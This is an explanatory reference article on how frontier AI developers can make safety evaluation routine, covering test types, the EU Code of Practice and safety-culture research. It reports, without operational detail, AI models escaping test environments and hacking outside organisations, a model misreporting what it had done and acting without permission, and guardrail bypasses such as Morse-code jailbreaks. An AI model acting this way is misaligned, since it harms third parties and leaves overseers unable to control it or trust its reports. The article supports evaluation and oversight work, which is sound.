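# What AI developers need for safety evaluation to become routine

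## What it means for safety evaluation to be routine

Safety evaluation is the structured testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and weak safeguards, to inform a decision about that model. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, test their own models and increasingly bring in outside evaluators. The practice is young, and *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) found the tests then in use ad hoc, hard to compare between companies and often too late to prevent harm.

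Many developers have since published policies in which they promise to test their models at set times. That promise is fairly easy to keep for one model when little else is going on. Making testing routine is harder, and requires both people who expect it and the means to do it.

### What evaluators test

A test of dangerous capability measures what a model can do when someone competent tries to get the most out of it. These tests usually cover help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, and autonomous AI research. Much of the work is elicitation, which uses better prompts, added tools or extra training to draw out the model's full ability, since a model may well succeed with a careful prompt after failing with a careless one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from an industry body, places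 these tests after a model has learned to follow instructions and before it gets its guardrails, which is typically when it performs best. The guide also describes uplift studies, which measure people's performance instead of the model's alone. One group gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt the steps of a laboratory protocol. The gap between the groups' results is an estimate of the risk that the model adds.

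According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm depends partly on the model's propensity, or tendency, to use it. Testers therefore put a model in situations where it could deceive its user, get around a restriction or resist a change to its goals, and count how often it does so.

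Safeguard tests check whether a developer's protections, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, can withstand attack. Testers try to get past them, often by posing as a particular kind of malicious user, a method known as red-teaming. A good result doesn't show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know a great deal about them, and someone who steals the model and removes the refusals can access all of that knowledge.

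A safety test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it looks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model can do. It also cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production. The 2025 edition describes a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release. Since one round of testing can miss such failures, there is a good case for testing repeatedly.

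### One model from plan to update

Suppose a company plans to build a model, Heron, using five times the computing power of its last model. Before Heron exists, the company can test the training data and a small trial model, both of which Weidinger and colleagues identify as early sources of warning. The results can help the company decide whether to use that data at all. The plan also includes a schedule for later tests. For timing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists considerations that include the planned increase in model size and how easily a company could reverse a deployment. Heron's fivefold increase is a reason to test early and frequently.

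During training, the company saves a copy of Heron, called a checkpoint, every week or two and runs a set of quick automated tests on it. Suppose the third checkpoint scores far above the old model at hacking. Someone now has to decide whether to carry on, guard the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more tightly, or run the expensive tests earlier than planned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards.

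Once Heron can follow instructions, the team runs its deep round of capability tests, using as much elicitation as it can. The results determine which safeguards Heron needs, and the team tests those safeguards once they are in place.

Then the company's own staff start using Heron, say to write code. A model with access to a company's systems can already do damage at this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with tests of the model's alignment and close monitoring of what it does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode from earlier that year that shows why. The company gave some staff a model that works alone for long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened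 the safeguards and then restored limited access. At this stage, Heron's developer decides who inside the company may use it, and with what permissions.

Before release, evaluators test the version that customers will get, and the evidence from every earlier round goes to whoever decides whether to release Heron, restrict it or hold it back. Two months later the product team gives Heron a web browser, which changes what it can do without changing its weights. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy recommends a fresh round of safeguard tests whenever a developer adds a tool, trains the model further or builds it into a larger system. The developer uses the results to help decide whether to ship the update.

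Weidinger and colleagues doubt that there is a single best moment to evaluate a technology, so Heron's company may not be able to save effort by testing only once. They cite Collingridge's dilemma, in which an early evaluation has more power to shape a technology but a late one gives a more accurate picture of it.

### Four criteria for a habit

A company could do everything in Heron's story once, because one manager cared, and never do it again. Habitual evaluation is a stronger condition. The definition used here is this reference's own working one and comes from no law or standard. Evaluation is habitual when:

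1. Development events trigger it. A new checkpoint, a new tool or a wider circle of users starts the test by default, and nobody has to propose it.
2. Skipping it needs a reason, which a named person writes down.
3. It survives deadlines and staff turnover. The test still happens in launch week, and after the engineer who built it has left.
4. Its results reach someone who can delay or change the model, early enough to do so.

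Weidinger and colleagues came close to this definition in 2023. They wanted evaluations to cover every relevant risk, happen regularly, carry real consequences, and become standardised and independent. The working definition keeps the regularity and the consequences. It leaves out standardisation and independence because those concern how good a test is, and a company can run a bad test regularly. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that when developers run a test often, they tend to tune the model to the score, which then stops measuring safety. They suggest keeping some tests hidden from the people who build the model.

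Outsiders rarely get to see whether evaluation results reach someone with authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony on this from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. That shows the committee has used its authority, but not whether evaluation results prompted either request.

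Safety evaluation isn't routine if a company tests only when a regulator asks, however careful the work, because the testing stops when the requests stop. A standing legal duty to test before every release is different, because each release triggers the evaluation. The evaluation can then be routine even if the company resents the duty, as long as it holds up under pressure and the results go to the right person.

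Suppose a script runs forty benchmarks on every checkpoint and posts the scores to a dashboard that nobody opens. The trigger works, skipping the tests would take deliberate effort, and they continue despite deadlines and resignations. The process still fails because nobody who can act on the results sees them. This is probably the most misleading of the three cases, since an outsider who counted tests would rate the company highly. The fix may be as simple as halting the run when a score exceeds some threshold, until a named person approves it.

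The last case is a thorough test that finishes two weeks after release. It can no longer delay the release, so the company should record it as skipped for that decision. The company can still use the findings to restrict or withdraw the model, or to shape the next update. Planned monitoring after release is different because its purpose is to catch what earlier tests missed.

### Culture, capacity and paper

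The four criteria depend on two prerequisites. One is safety culture, the set of beliefs, values and norms about risk that members of an organisation share and act on. The idea has a long and disputed history in other hazardous industries. Safety culture matters most when a rule is inconvenient and nobody is checking. Where it is strong, engineers find it strange to ship without the test, managers who skip it expect questions, and staff quickly report bad results to their superiors.

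Evaluation capacity is the staff, expertise, time, compute, tooling, information and model access available for testing. Even a team that believes in evaluation will produce a weak test, or none, if it has three days, no spare processors and no access to the model without its safeguards. The shortage is easiest to see among external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

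Having a written policy on safety evaluation is not the same as evaluating routinely. The policy is usually a safety framework, in which a company publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compares twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine specify when or how often evaluations take place, seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities, and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies have kept revising these documents. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company's practices line up with Californian and European rules.

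A framework that sets triggers and names the person who must approve an exception doesn't by itself provide evaluators, a free week before launch or motivation for a tired team. OpenAI has had a framework for years. Yet ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California alleges in a lawsuit that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court may reject that allegation, but the framework's existence alone wouldn't disprove it.

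System cards, the reports that companies publish with their models to describe tests and results, have a similar limit. A system card is decent evidence that the company ran certain tests on that model, but much weaker evidence that it would have run them if a rival's launch had been a week away.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed public standard for all this. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The drafting chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

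Companies that sign commit to something close to Heron's timetable. They run lighter tests at trigger points defined by, for example, training compute, development stage or user access. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and they proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. If they later change the model enough to undermine that judgement, they reassess it before releasing the changed version. They also write a Model Report, which is similar to a system card but more detailed, for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The public may see only a summary. Resources and "a healthy risk culture" appear as separate measures, so the drafters evidently did not expect either to guarantee the other.

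The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. The signatories it lists include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not listed, and declared in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025).

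Under the Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET therefore goes too far in describing the reward for signing as a "presumption of conformity". Signatories do get an easier way to show compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, while other providers must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information and model access. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

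The Act's obligations for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission can request information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

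The first hard case concerns testing. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's inquiries had raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. A Commission official partly answered it in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the law applies least to checkpoints and internal use, where a company's own habits matter most, even though signatories of the Code have promised to assess risk throughout a model's life.

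Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that by early December 2026 the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

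## Safety culture and what the concept can explain

The Code of Practice asks its signatories to have a healthy risk culture. This request draws on the idea of safety culture, which came from the nuclear industry about forty years ago, when experts used it to explain the explosion at Chernobyl. The idea has since spread to aviation, oil, medicine and AI. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can measure a safety culture or create one on purpose.

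### Chernobyl and the definition

*Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a sociologist's review of the literature, quotes a spokesman for the American chemical industry who used the term "safety culture" in 1984, after the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. He suggested that other countries lacked America's sense of safety, but eight months after Bhopal, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. In 1986 an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a report on Chernobyl and used the term for what it found missing. The group later wrote that it had coined the term, although the spokesman had used it two years before the report.

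The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) gives the nuclear experts' definition, which has lasted. It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, of organisations as well as individuals, that make safety "an overriding priority" and give safety issues at nuclear plants "the attention warranted by their significance". Management provides a framework of policies, clear responsibilities and resources, and staff at every level respond to it. People have to think about what they are doing as well as follow good procedures. The IAEA has since widened the definition beyond nuclear plants, as the 2016 wording in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows.

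The definition leaves open who decides what is significant. Silbey quotes Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and called this "the crux of the quandary". Everyone at an AI company might sincerely agree that dangerous test results deserve serious attention and still disagree about whether a jump in hacking scores is dangerous. The IAEA's framework also includes adequate staff and funding, which are part of evaluation capacity rather than culture in the narrower sense.

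Chernobyl is a good case for judging what the concept can explain. The reactor exploded during a test, and the 1986 report relied on a Soviet account that put nearly all the blame on the operators. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised that view after new evidence came out. Some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. The control rods, which should have shut the reactor down, could briefly strengthen the reaction as they went in. Engineers had discovered this at another plant in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The operators also made serious mistakes. When they couldn't get the reactor to the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200.

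The expert group concluded that the accident resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including its designers and regulators. That's plausible, but if the whole industry shared the culture, it can't explain why this reactor exploded and the others didn't. The faulty rods and the improvised test explain that. Culture better explains why the 1983 discovery changed so little and why the operators felt free to change the test halfway through.

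The group also made its diagnosis after the explosion, when a bad culture is easy to find. Anyone judging an AI company needs to spot a bad culture before an accident, as the IAEA tries to do with its on-site culture assessments at nuclear plants.

### One rule at three levels

The National Academies' *Safety Culture* summarises a model by Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture. He held that a culture consists of visible artefacts, stated beliefs and values, and underlying assumptions. People learn these assumptions by solving problems together, and eventually take them for granted.

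Suppose the company that built Heron has a rule that no model ships untested. The artefacts include the written rule, the release form with a space for the evaluator's signature, and the meeting where someone presents the results. The stated values are what people say about the rule, such as the chief executive's statement to staff that safety comes before launch dates. The underlying assumptions are harder to see because nobody states them. Staff may assume that a new model could be dangerous until someone has checked it, or that it's basically fine and the test is a formality.

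Staff at an AI developer may assume that a model could be dangerous, or they may see safety testing as paperwork. Both groups can fill in the same evaluation forms and give the same speeches about safety, but they will react differently to a bad test result a few days before launch. People who assume the model could be dangerous will argue about how long to delay, while people who see the test as paperwork will argue about whether it was fair. The latter may also accept a rerun of a few of last year's benchmarks as sufficient testing.

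Schein's advice for finding the assumptions, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, was to look for conflicts between what an organisation does and what it says it values, and then work out what drives the behaviour. If Heron's company had granted exceptions to its rule for its last three releases, an investigator would ask why. Perhaps staff believe that the world is safer if they release before a less careful rival does. A survey question about whether they value safety would not reveal this belief, because they would all sincerely answer yes. However, the method depends heavily on the investigator, and two people could infer different assumptions from the same exceptions.

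### What a safety culture consists of

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, wanted something more practical. He called the IAEA's definition a "motherhood" statement, meaning that it describes an ideal without explaining how to reach it. Reason, a psychologist, starts from the problem that people who rarely see an accident forget to be afraid. The best substitute for accidents is data about errors and near misses. In what he calls an informed culture, the people who run a system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe. That depends on four other things:

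- A reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors. An engineer who discovers that she ran last month's hacking test with a broken tool, so that the score was too low, tells her colleagues.
- A just culture, in which people know where the line runs between honest mistakes and reckless conduct. Reason rejects a blanket amnesty, because staff wouldn't find it credible or fair.
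- A flexible culture, in which control passes to the experts on the spot during an emergency and returns to managers afterwards. At an AI company, the evaluator on duty at 3 a.m. could halt a training run.
- A learning culture, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions from its data and makes major changes when it has to.

Reason treats an informed culture as roughly the same as a safety culture. His most concrete evidence is about reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't discipline them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. Reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. British Airways promised not to discipline staff over incidents they reported, except in rare cases, and reports more than tripled between 1990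 and 1995. Between early 1993 and early 1995, the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds. The growth in reporting is decent evidence that people report more when they are protected from punishment. The drop in serious reports is weaker evidence that flying became safer, since many other things at the airline could have changed.

Badly chosen incentives can undermine a safety culture. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. An AI company that paid bonuses to teams whose models passed every safety test would run the same risk.

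### From pathological to generative

Another popular tool sorts organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, described three types, and DORA's *Generative organizational culture* applies them to software organisations. Pathological organisations focus on power and punish messengers. Bureaucratic ones focus on rules and neglect messengers. Generative ones focus mainly on performance and train people to bring bad news. When something fails, according to Geraghty's version of the typology in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*, pathological organisations look for a scapegoat, bureaucratic ones seek justice and generative ones hold an inquiry.

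Later researchers expanded the three types into a five-step ladder, as *The “Transparency for Safety” Triangle* recounts. The middle column below follows Hudson's 2003 version, as summarised in *Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index*. The examples on the right are hypothetical.

| Step | What drives safety | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Business goals and fear of the regulator | The company tests when it expects a regulator to ask |
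| Reactive | The latest incident | It writes a test after a model has caused harm |
| Calculative | Management systems and the data that managers demand | It runs forty benchmarks on every checkpoint, and few people read the scores |
| Proactive | Growing initiative from the workforce | Engineers propose tests for risks that nobody has seen yet |
| Generative | Participation at every level, with safety as part of the business | Nobody considers a model finished before its tests |

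The ladder is useful for self-assessment, but the evidence for it is fairly limited. Case studies fit Westrum's types well, while systematic tests are rare and have had mixed results. A single rating for a whole company can also hide differences between teams, since its safety team may be proactive while its product team is reactive. Reacting can also be the right response, as it was when OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in 2026 and the failures were turned into new tests.

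### Safety climate and accident rates

Reason thinks safety culture probably explains most of the difference in accident risk between airlines. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, even though airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards. But nobody measured culture in this comparison, and differences in money, airports and regulators could account for much of the gap.

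Researchers usually measure safety climate, which is how much staff say, typically in a survey, that their organisation values safety at a given time. Safety culture is deeper and changes more slowly, and climate is roughly how that culture looks at the time of the survey. Silbey complains that researchers often treat the two as the same, defining culture as something a group shares and then measuring it by asking individuals about their attitudes.

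Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared climate scores with accidents. In 2006 Sharon Clarke found a correlation of about −0.22. Workplaces with a better climate had somewhat fewer accidents, but climate accounted for only about 5% of the variation. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation, about −0.39, for the climate that a whole work group shares. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted injuries. So some of the correlation probably arises because people think less of their employer's commitment to safety after a colleague has an accident.

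These studies mostly count ordinary workplace injuries, which are weak evidence about rare disasters. The standard example is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an accident in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to Silbey, BP had relied heavily on injury rates to judge its safety, and because those rates were improving, it wrongly believed that it had its larger risks under control. An independent panel later distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips and falls, from process safety, which depends on the design, engineering and maintenance of the plant. A company can prevent falls among its staff without improving its maintenance.

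Disasters are hard to study directly because they are rare. A company that has gone ten years without one may be safe or just lucky, and it is hard to tell which from a climate survey.

An AI developer faces the same temptation as BP to judge its safety by its minor failures. It has plenty of data on these, such as offensive replies and service outages, and can watch the numbers improve every month. But they are little evidence of whether it would notice that a new model can help someone make a pathogen. A staff survey is still worth running, but only if someone acts on the answers. It could, for example, identify a team whose members are afraid to report problems. *High-Reliability Health Care* reports that many hospitals regularly survey their staff about safety culture, but few analyse the results.

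### Whether good organisation can prevent disasters

With so few disasters to count, researchers have studied organisations that seem to avoid them. High-reliability theory grew out of work on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, some of which run hazardous technology with few accidents. Its supporters attribute this record to how the organisations work. The organisations build in backups, let people close to a problem make quick decisions, and train constantly, including with simulations. They also worry constantly about failure and treat small anomalies as information about the state of the system.

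Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is much more pessimistic. He argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its many parts interact in ways that operators can't directly observe. It is tightly coupled when one step quickly follows another, with little slack and few alternatives, so that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Parts always break sooner or later, and in a system with both features, small faults will sometimes combine into a catastrophe.

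When Scott Sagan tested these ideas on the American nuclear arsenal, he found repeated near misses in previously classified records. The arsenal had looked like a success for high-reliability theory because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In one near miss, in 1968, a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. The military kept such bombers in the air as a backup to ensure that the United States could retaliate after any attack, so the redundancy had created the danger. Sagan also found that rivalry and secrecy prevented the military from learning from one incident to the next.

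Silbey thinks this evidence discredits the core of high-reliability theory. That seems too strong. The near misses show that the arsenal was much less safe than it looked, but a supporter could reply that an organisation this secretive never qualified as highly reliable. Such a reply is always available, though, which is a weakness in the theory. Silbey notes that when an organisation with all the right features has an accident, supporters tend to blame poor management or change the criteria. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, since a system with a clean record may not have failed yet.

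The two camps may also both be partly right. Good organisation could make accidents much rarer without eliminating the risk. How much the remaining risk matters depends on how bad the worst accident would be. Society tolerates a very low rate of plane crashes, but even a very low rate may be too high if one failure could kill millions of people.

High-reliability theory is mainly a reason for AI developers to invest in their testers. Testers should look into an odd score on a checkpoint even if it is below the official threshold, and they need the authority to stop a training run without waiting for a manager. The company should also rehearse what it will do when a test finds something alarming.

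Perrow's theory is more of a reason to change the system itself. A developer can loosen the coupling by leaving time between the last test and the launch, and by keeping the old model ready in case it has to switch back. It can reduce complexity by giving a model fewer tools and permissions. If neither is possible, it may have to decide not to build some systems. Testing can also be hazardous itself, as the escapes from test environments in summer 2026 showed.

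Even a very reliable model may not be safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In predictive policing, for example, developers may remove the measurable bias from a model's outputs, but officers can still use the model in ways that lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. If developers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Chernobyl to argue that a disaster can happen without any single part failing. It goes too far in saying that investigators found no departures from procedure, because the operators had improvised the test. The general point still holds, so a developer can test its model thoroughly and still miss dangers that come from how people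 use it.

### Whether managers can install a culture

Social scientists disagree about whether culture is something an organisation has, which managers can change, or something it is, which emerges from everyone in it. Reason takes the first view, and deliberately writes of "engineering" a safety culture. He follows the anthropologist Geert Hofstede in accepting that executives can't easily change adults' values. But they can change practices, such as how the company handles an error report, and he thinks shared practices mainly shape an organisation's culture.

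Silbey objects that this treats culture as a tool. In her view, culture is the context in which people make sense of events and decide how to act, so a manager can't simply adjust it and expect fewer accidents. Talk of a shared culture also tends to hide the competing interests and unequal power within an organisation, and it often directs attention to the people with the least authority. BP, for example, named worker fatigue as a root cause of the Texas City accident. The independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) similarly worry that researchers who narrow culture down to safety culture lose much of the broader concept's rigour.

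Silbey also connects the popularity of safety culture with the retreat of regulation. She found more than 2,250 articles from 2000 to 2007 that mentioned it, compared with 570 in the previous decade. She doesn't claim that one caused the other, and the timing alone proves little. The connection is still a reason to be wary when a company offers its culture as a substitute for outside rules.

Kroll and colleagues apply her objection to AI. They argue that a company can't simply introduce a culture and expect it to reduce risk predictably. Culture affects which actions people consider possible and legitimate. In a good culture, a junior evaluator may feel able to say that a model isn't ready. Whether the launch then stops depends on who has authority, and on whether the company has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

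The main reply to Silbey is that particular practices do change what people do. Kroll and colleagues accept this, citing research on team training, which can help people overcome rigid hierarchies and build a shared understanding of what a system is doing. They think some of this training substantially improves safety, though they don't quantify the effect. But experiments with devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the group, have found limited effects when the dissent isn't genuine or when everyone regards it as a formality. An AI company that appoints an official sceptic for its launch meetings may gain little.

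This reply supports Reason's claim about practices but leaves much of Silbey's objection unanswered. Training may teach a junior evaluator to speak up without giving her any power over the launch. Silbey's objection applies most strongly to a company that runs a training course and then concludes that it has fixed its culture.

Software companies already have a practice that deals with power more directly. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, a company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate. When a service exceeds this allowance, called an error budget, delaying new launches becomes acceptable despite the cost. Leaders can often override the rule, but they have to justify the override in a later review. Kroll and colleagues think this works largely because leaders commit before any particular launch is at stake.

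A developer could do the same with safety tests, but would probably find the commitment harder to keep. Downtime costs a company money almost immediately, while a model with an undetected dangerous ability may cost its developer nothing for years. Kroll and colleagues argue that when safety conflicts with a company's interests in this way, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

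## The beliefs and norms that make developers evaluate by default

Outside rules can oblige a company to run a test, but its staff still decide how hard to look for problems and what to do when they find one. Those decisions depend on what people at the company believe about their models and expect of one another. Five norms seem to matter most for whether evaluation becomes a habit:

1. A model counts as unsafe until someone has tested it.
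2. Bad results are welcome.
3. Results can stop or delay a release.
4. Evaluators do not answer to the people who gain from the launch.
5. Anyone may raise a concern without penalty.

Public administration specialists worked on a similar problem well before AI companies did. In *Building an Evaluative Culture for Effective Evaluation and Results Management* (2008), the Canadian evaluation specialist John Mayne argued that public bodies need an "evaluative culture", in which they deliberately look for evidence about their own performance, make time to learn from it, and are willing to experiment and change. Where this culture is weak, a body may gather plenty of results but use them mainly in reports to outsiders, or claim to want evidence while discouraging people from questioning how things are done. An AI developer could have the same problem if it publishes a polished system card but nobody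 disagrees in its launch meetings.

A public body evaluating a job-training scheme mostly wants to know whether the scheme works, and it can usually fix a mistake the following year. Mayne could therefore encourage managers to take deliberate risks and learn from failure. That advice is much more doubtful for developers of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

In his preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim recommends red-teaming and putting safety ahead of profit, but sees several obstacles: people disagree about which risks matter most, there are few standard safety practices, and cultures are hard to change. Staff who can't agree on what might go wrong will also disagree about which tests a model has to pass.

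### A model counts as unsafe until someone has tested it

This norm rests on the belief that a new model may have unintended abilities that nobody has noticed yet. A lack of evidence of danger therefore means little until someone has looked properly.

In practice, the norm is about who has the burden of proof. Suppose Heron's hacking test gives an unclear result because half the tasks crashed. The launch goes ahead if staff think evaluators have to prove danger, but waits for a rerun if they think the product team has to show the model is safe enough.

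An outsider could look for the norm in a company's defaults. If the norm held, a new checkpoint would start with few users, few tools and no internet access, and someone would have to justify expanding any of these. Staff would treat an inconclusive test as not passed.

In 2025, OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argued over the burden of proof for releasing models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted the company's current approach with its caution over GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. Brundage accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the post favoured releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

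The original wording of OpenAI's post partly supports Brundage's reading. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a version that linked OpenAI's old view with caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. The current version is slightly kinder, calling the caution "outsized" and connecting it with safety lessons. Brundage's reading probably goes too far, because OpenAI also commits in the post to testing before deployment and to acting before risks fully materialise. But a company can do both and still favour release when the test results are unclear.

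A run of good luck tends to weaken this norm. Each launch without a disaster makes the starting assumption look more excessive, while the drawbacks of waiting are obvious every time.

Taken literally, the norm is also impossible to satisfy. No test can show that a model is completely safe, so a developer who read the norm strictly would never release anything, and one who read it loosely would treat a finished test as proof of safety. It is sensible to demand more evidence where more could go wrong, so a small model that summarises emails needs less than Heron does. The recitals of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, take this approach. They call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and let companies reuse earlier assessments that still apply. They also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, which is close to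 the norm itself.

### Bad results are welcome

If Heron can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so whether or not anyone at the company knows. Finding this out through a test doesn't make anything worse, and the problem is usually easier to deal with if it's found early. People who really believe this will treat a bad result as useful news.

One sign that a team welcomes bad results is that it checks surprisingly good results just as hard. Almost any team will look for a bug in the test when a model does alarmingly badly, but fewer will when a model looks surprisingly safe. A team that welcomes bad results also gives credit to the person who found the fault.

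OpenAI gave a fairly good public example in autumn 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done for users, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI disclosed this even though a company has little commercial reason to volunteer that its new model is worse than the old one.

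Lawyers may discourage bad news more than managers do. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California uses the company's failures as evidence against it. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the summer's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company that carefully records its near misses also creates evidence its opponents could use. Evidently to address this problem, the Code provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company in its dealings with the AI Office, but it wouldn't bind a court in California.

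Rewarding evaluators for reporting bad results can also encourage them to chase dramatic findings and exaggerate. An alarming result about a model's power can even serve as advertising. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), jokes that the standard way to praise a new model is now to collapse to the floor as if at the sight of a nuclear explosion. A company would do better to reward accuracy, for example by tracking which findings hold up when a second team repeats the test.

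### Results can stop or delay a release

Weidinger and colleagues wanted evaluations to have consequences. If a bad score never changes anything, staff soon notice and put less effort into the tests. This norm depends on developers believing that they choose the launch date and can change it in response to evidence.

The clearest sign that test results can stop a launch is a record of delays. A company that has never postponed a model may just have had good models, but after a dozen launches it becomes more likely that bad results wouldn't stop a launch. Other signs are that the company sets its thresholds before it sees the scores and waits for the tests to finish before it announces a launch date.

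OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the problems that Jain described, so those tests had consequences. The case is decent but not strong evidence of the norm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem. Its predecessor was also less than a month old, so the company probably gave up fairly little by cancelling. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that does alarmingly well at biology.

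OpenAI now describes this as a general procedure. In November 2026 it wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to outside customers. It also said that its new requirements slow down releases. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, wording that allows for decisions that neither body examines.

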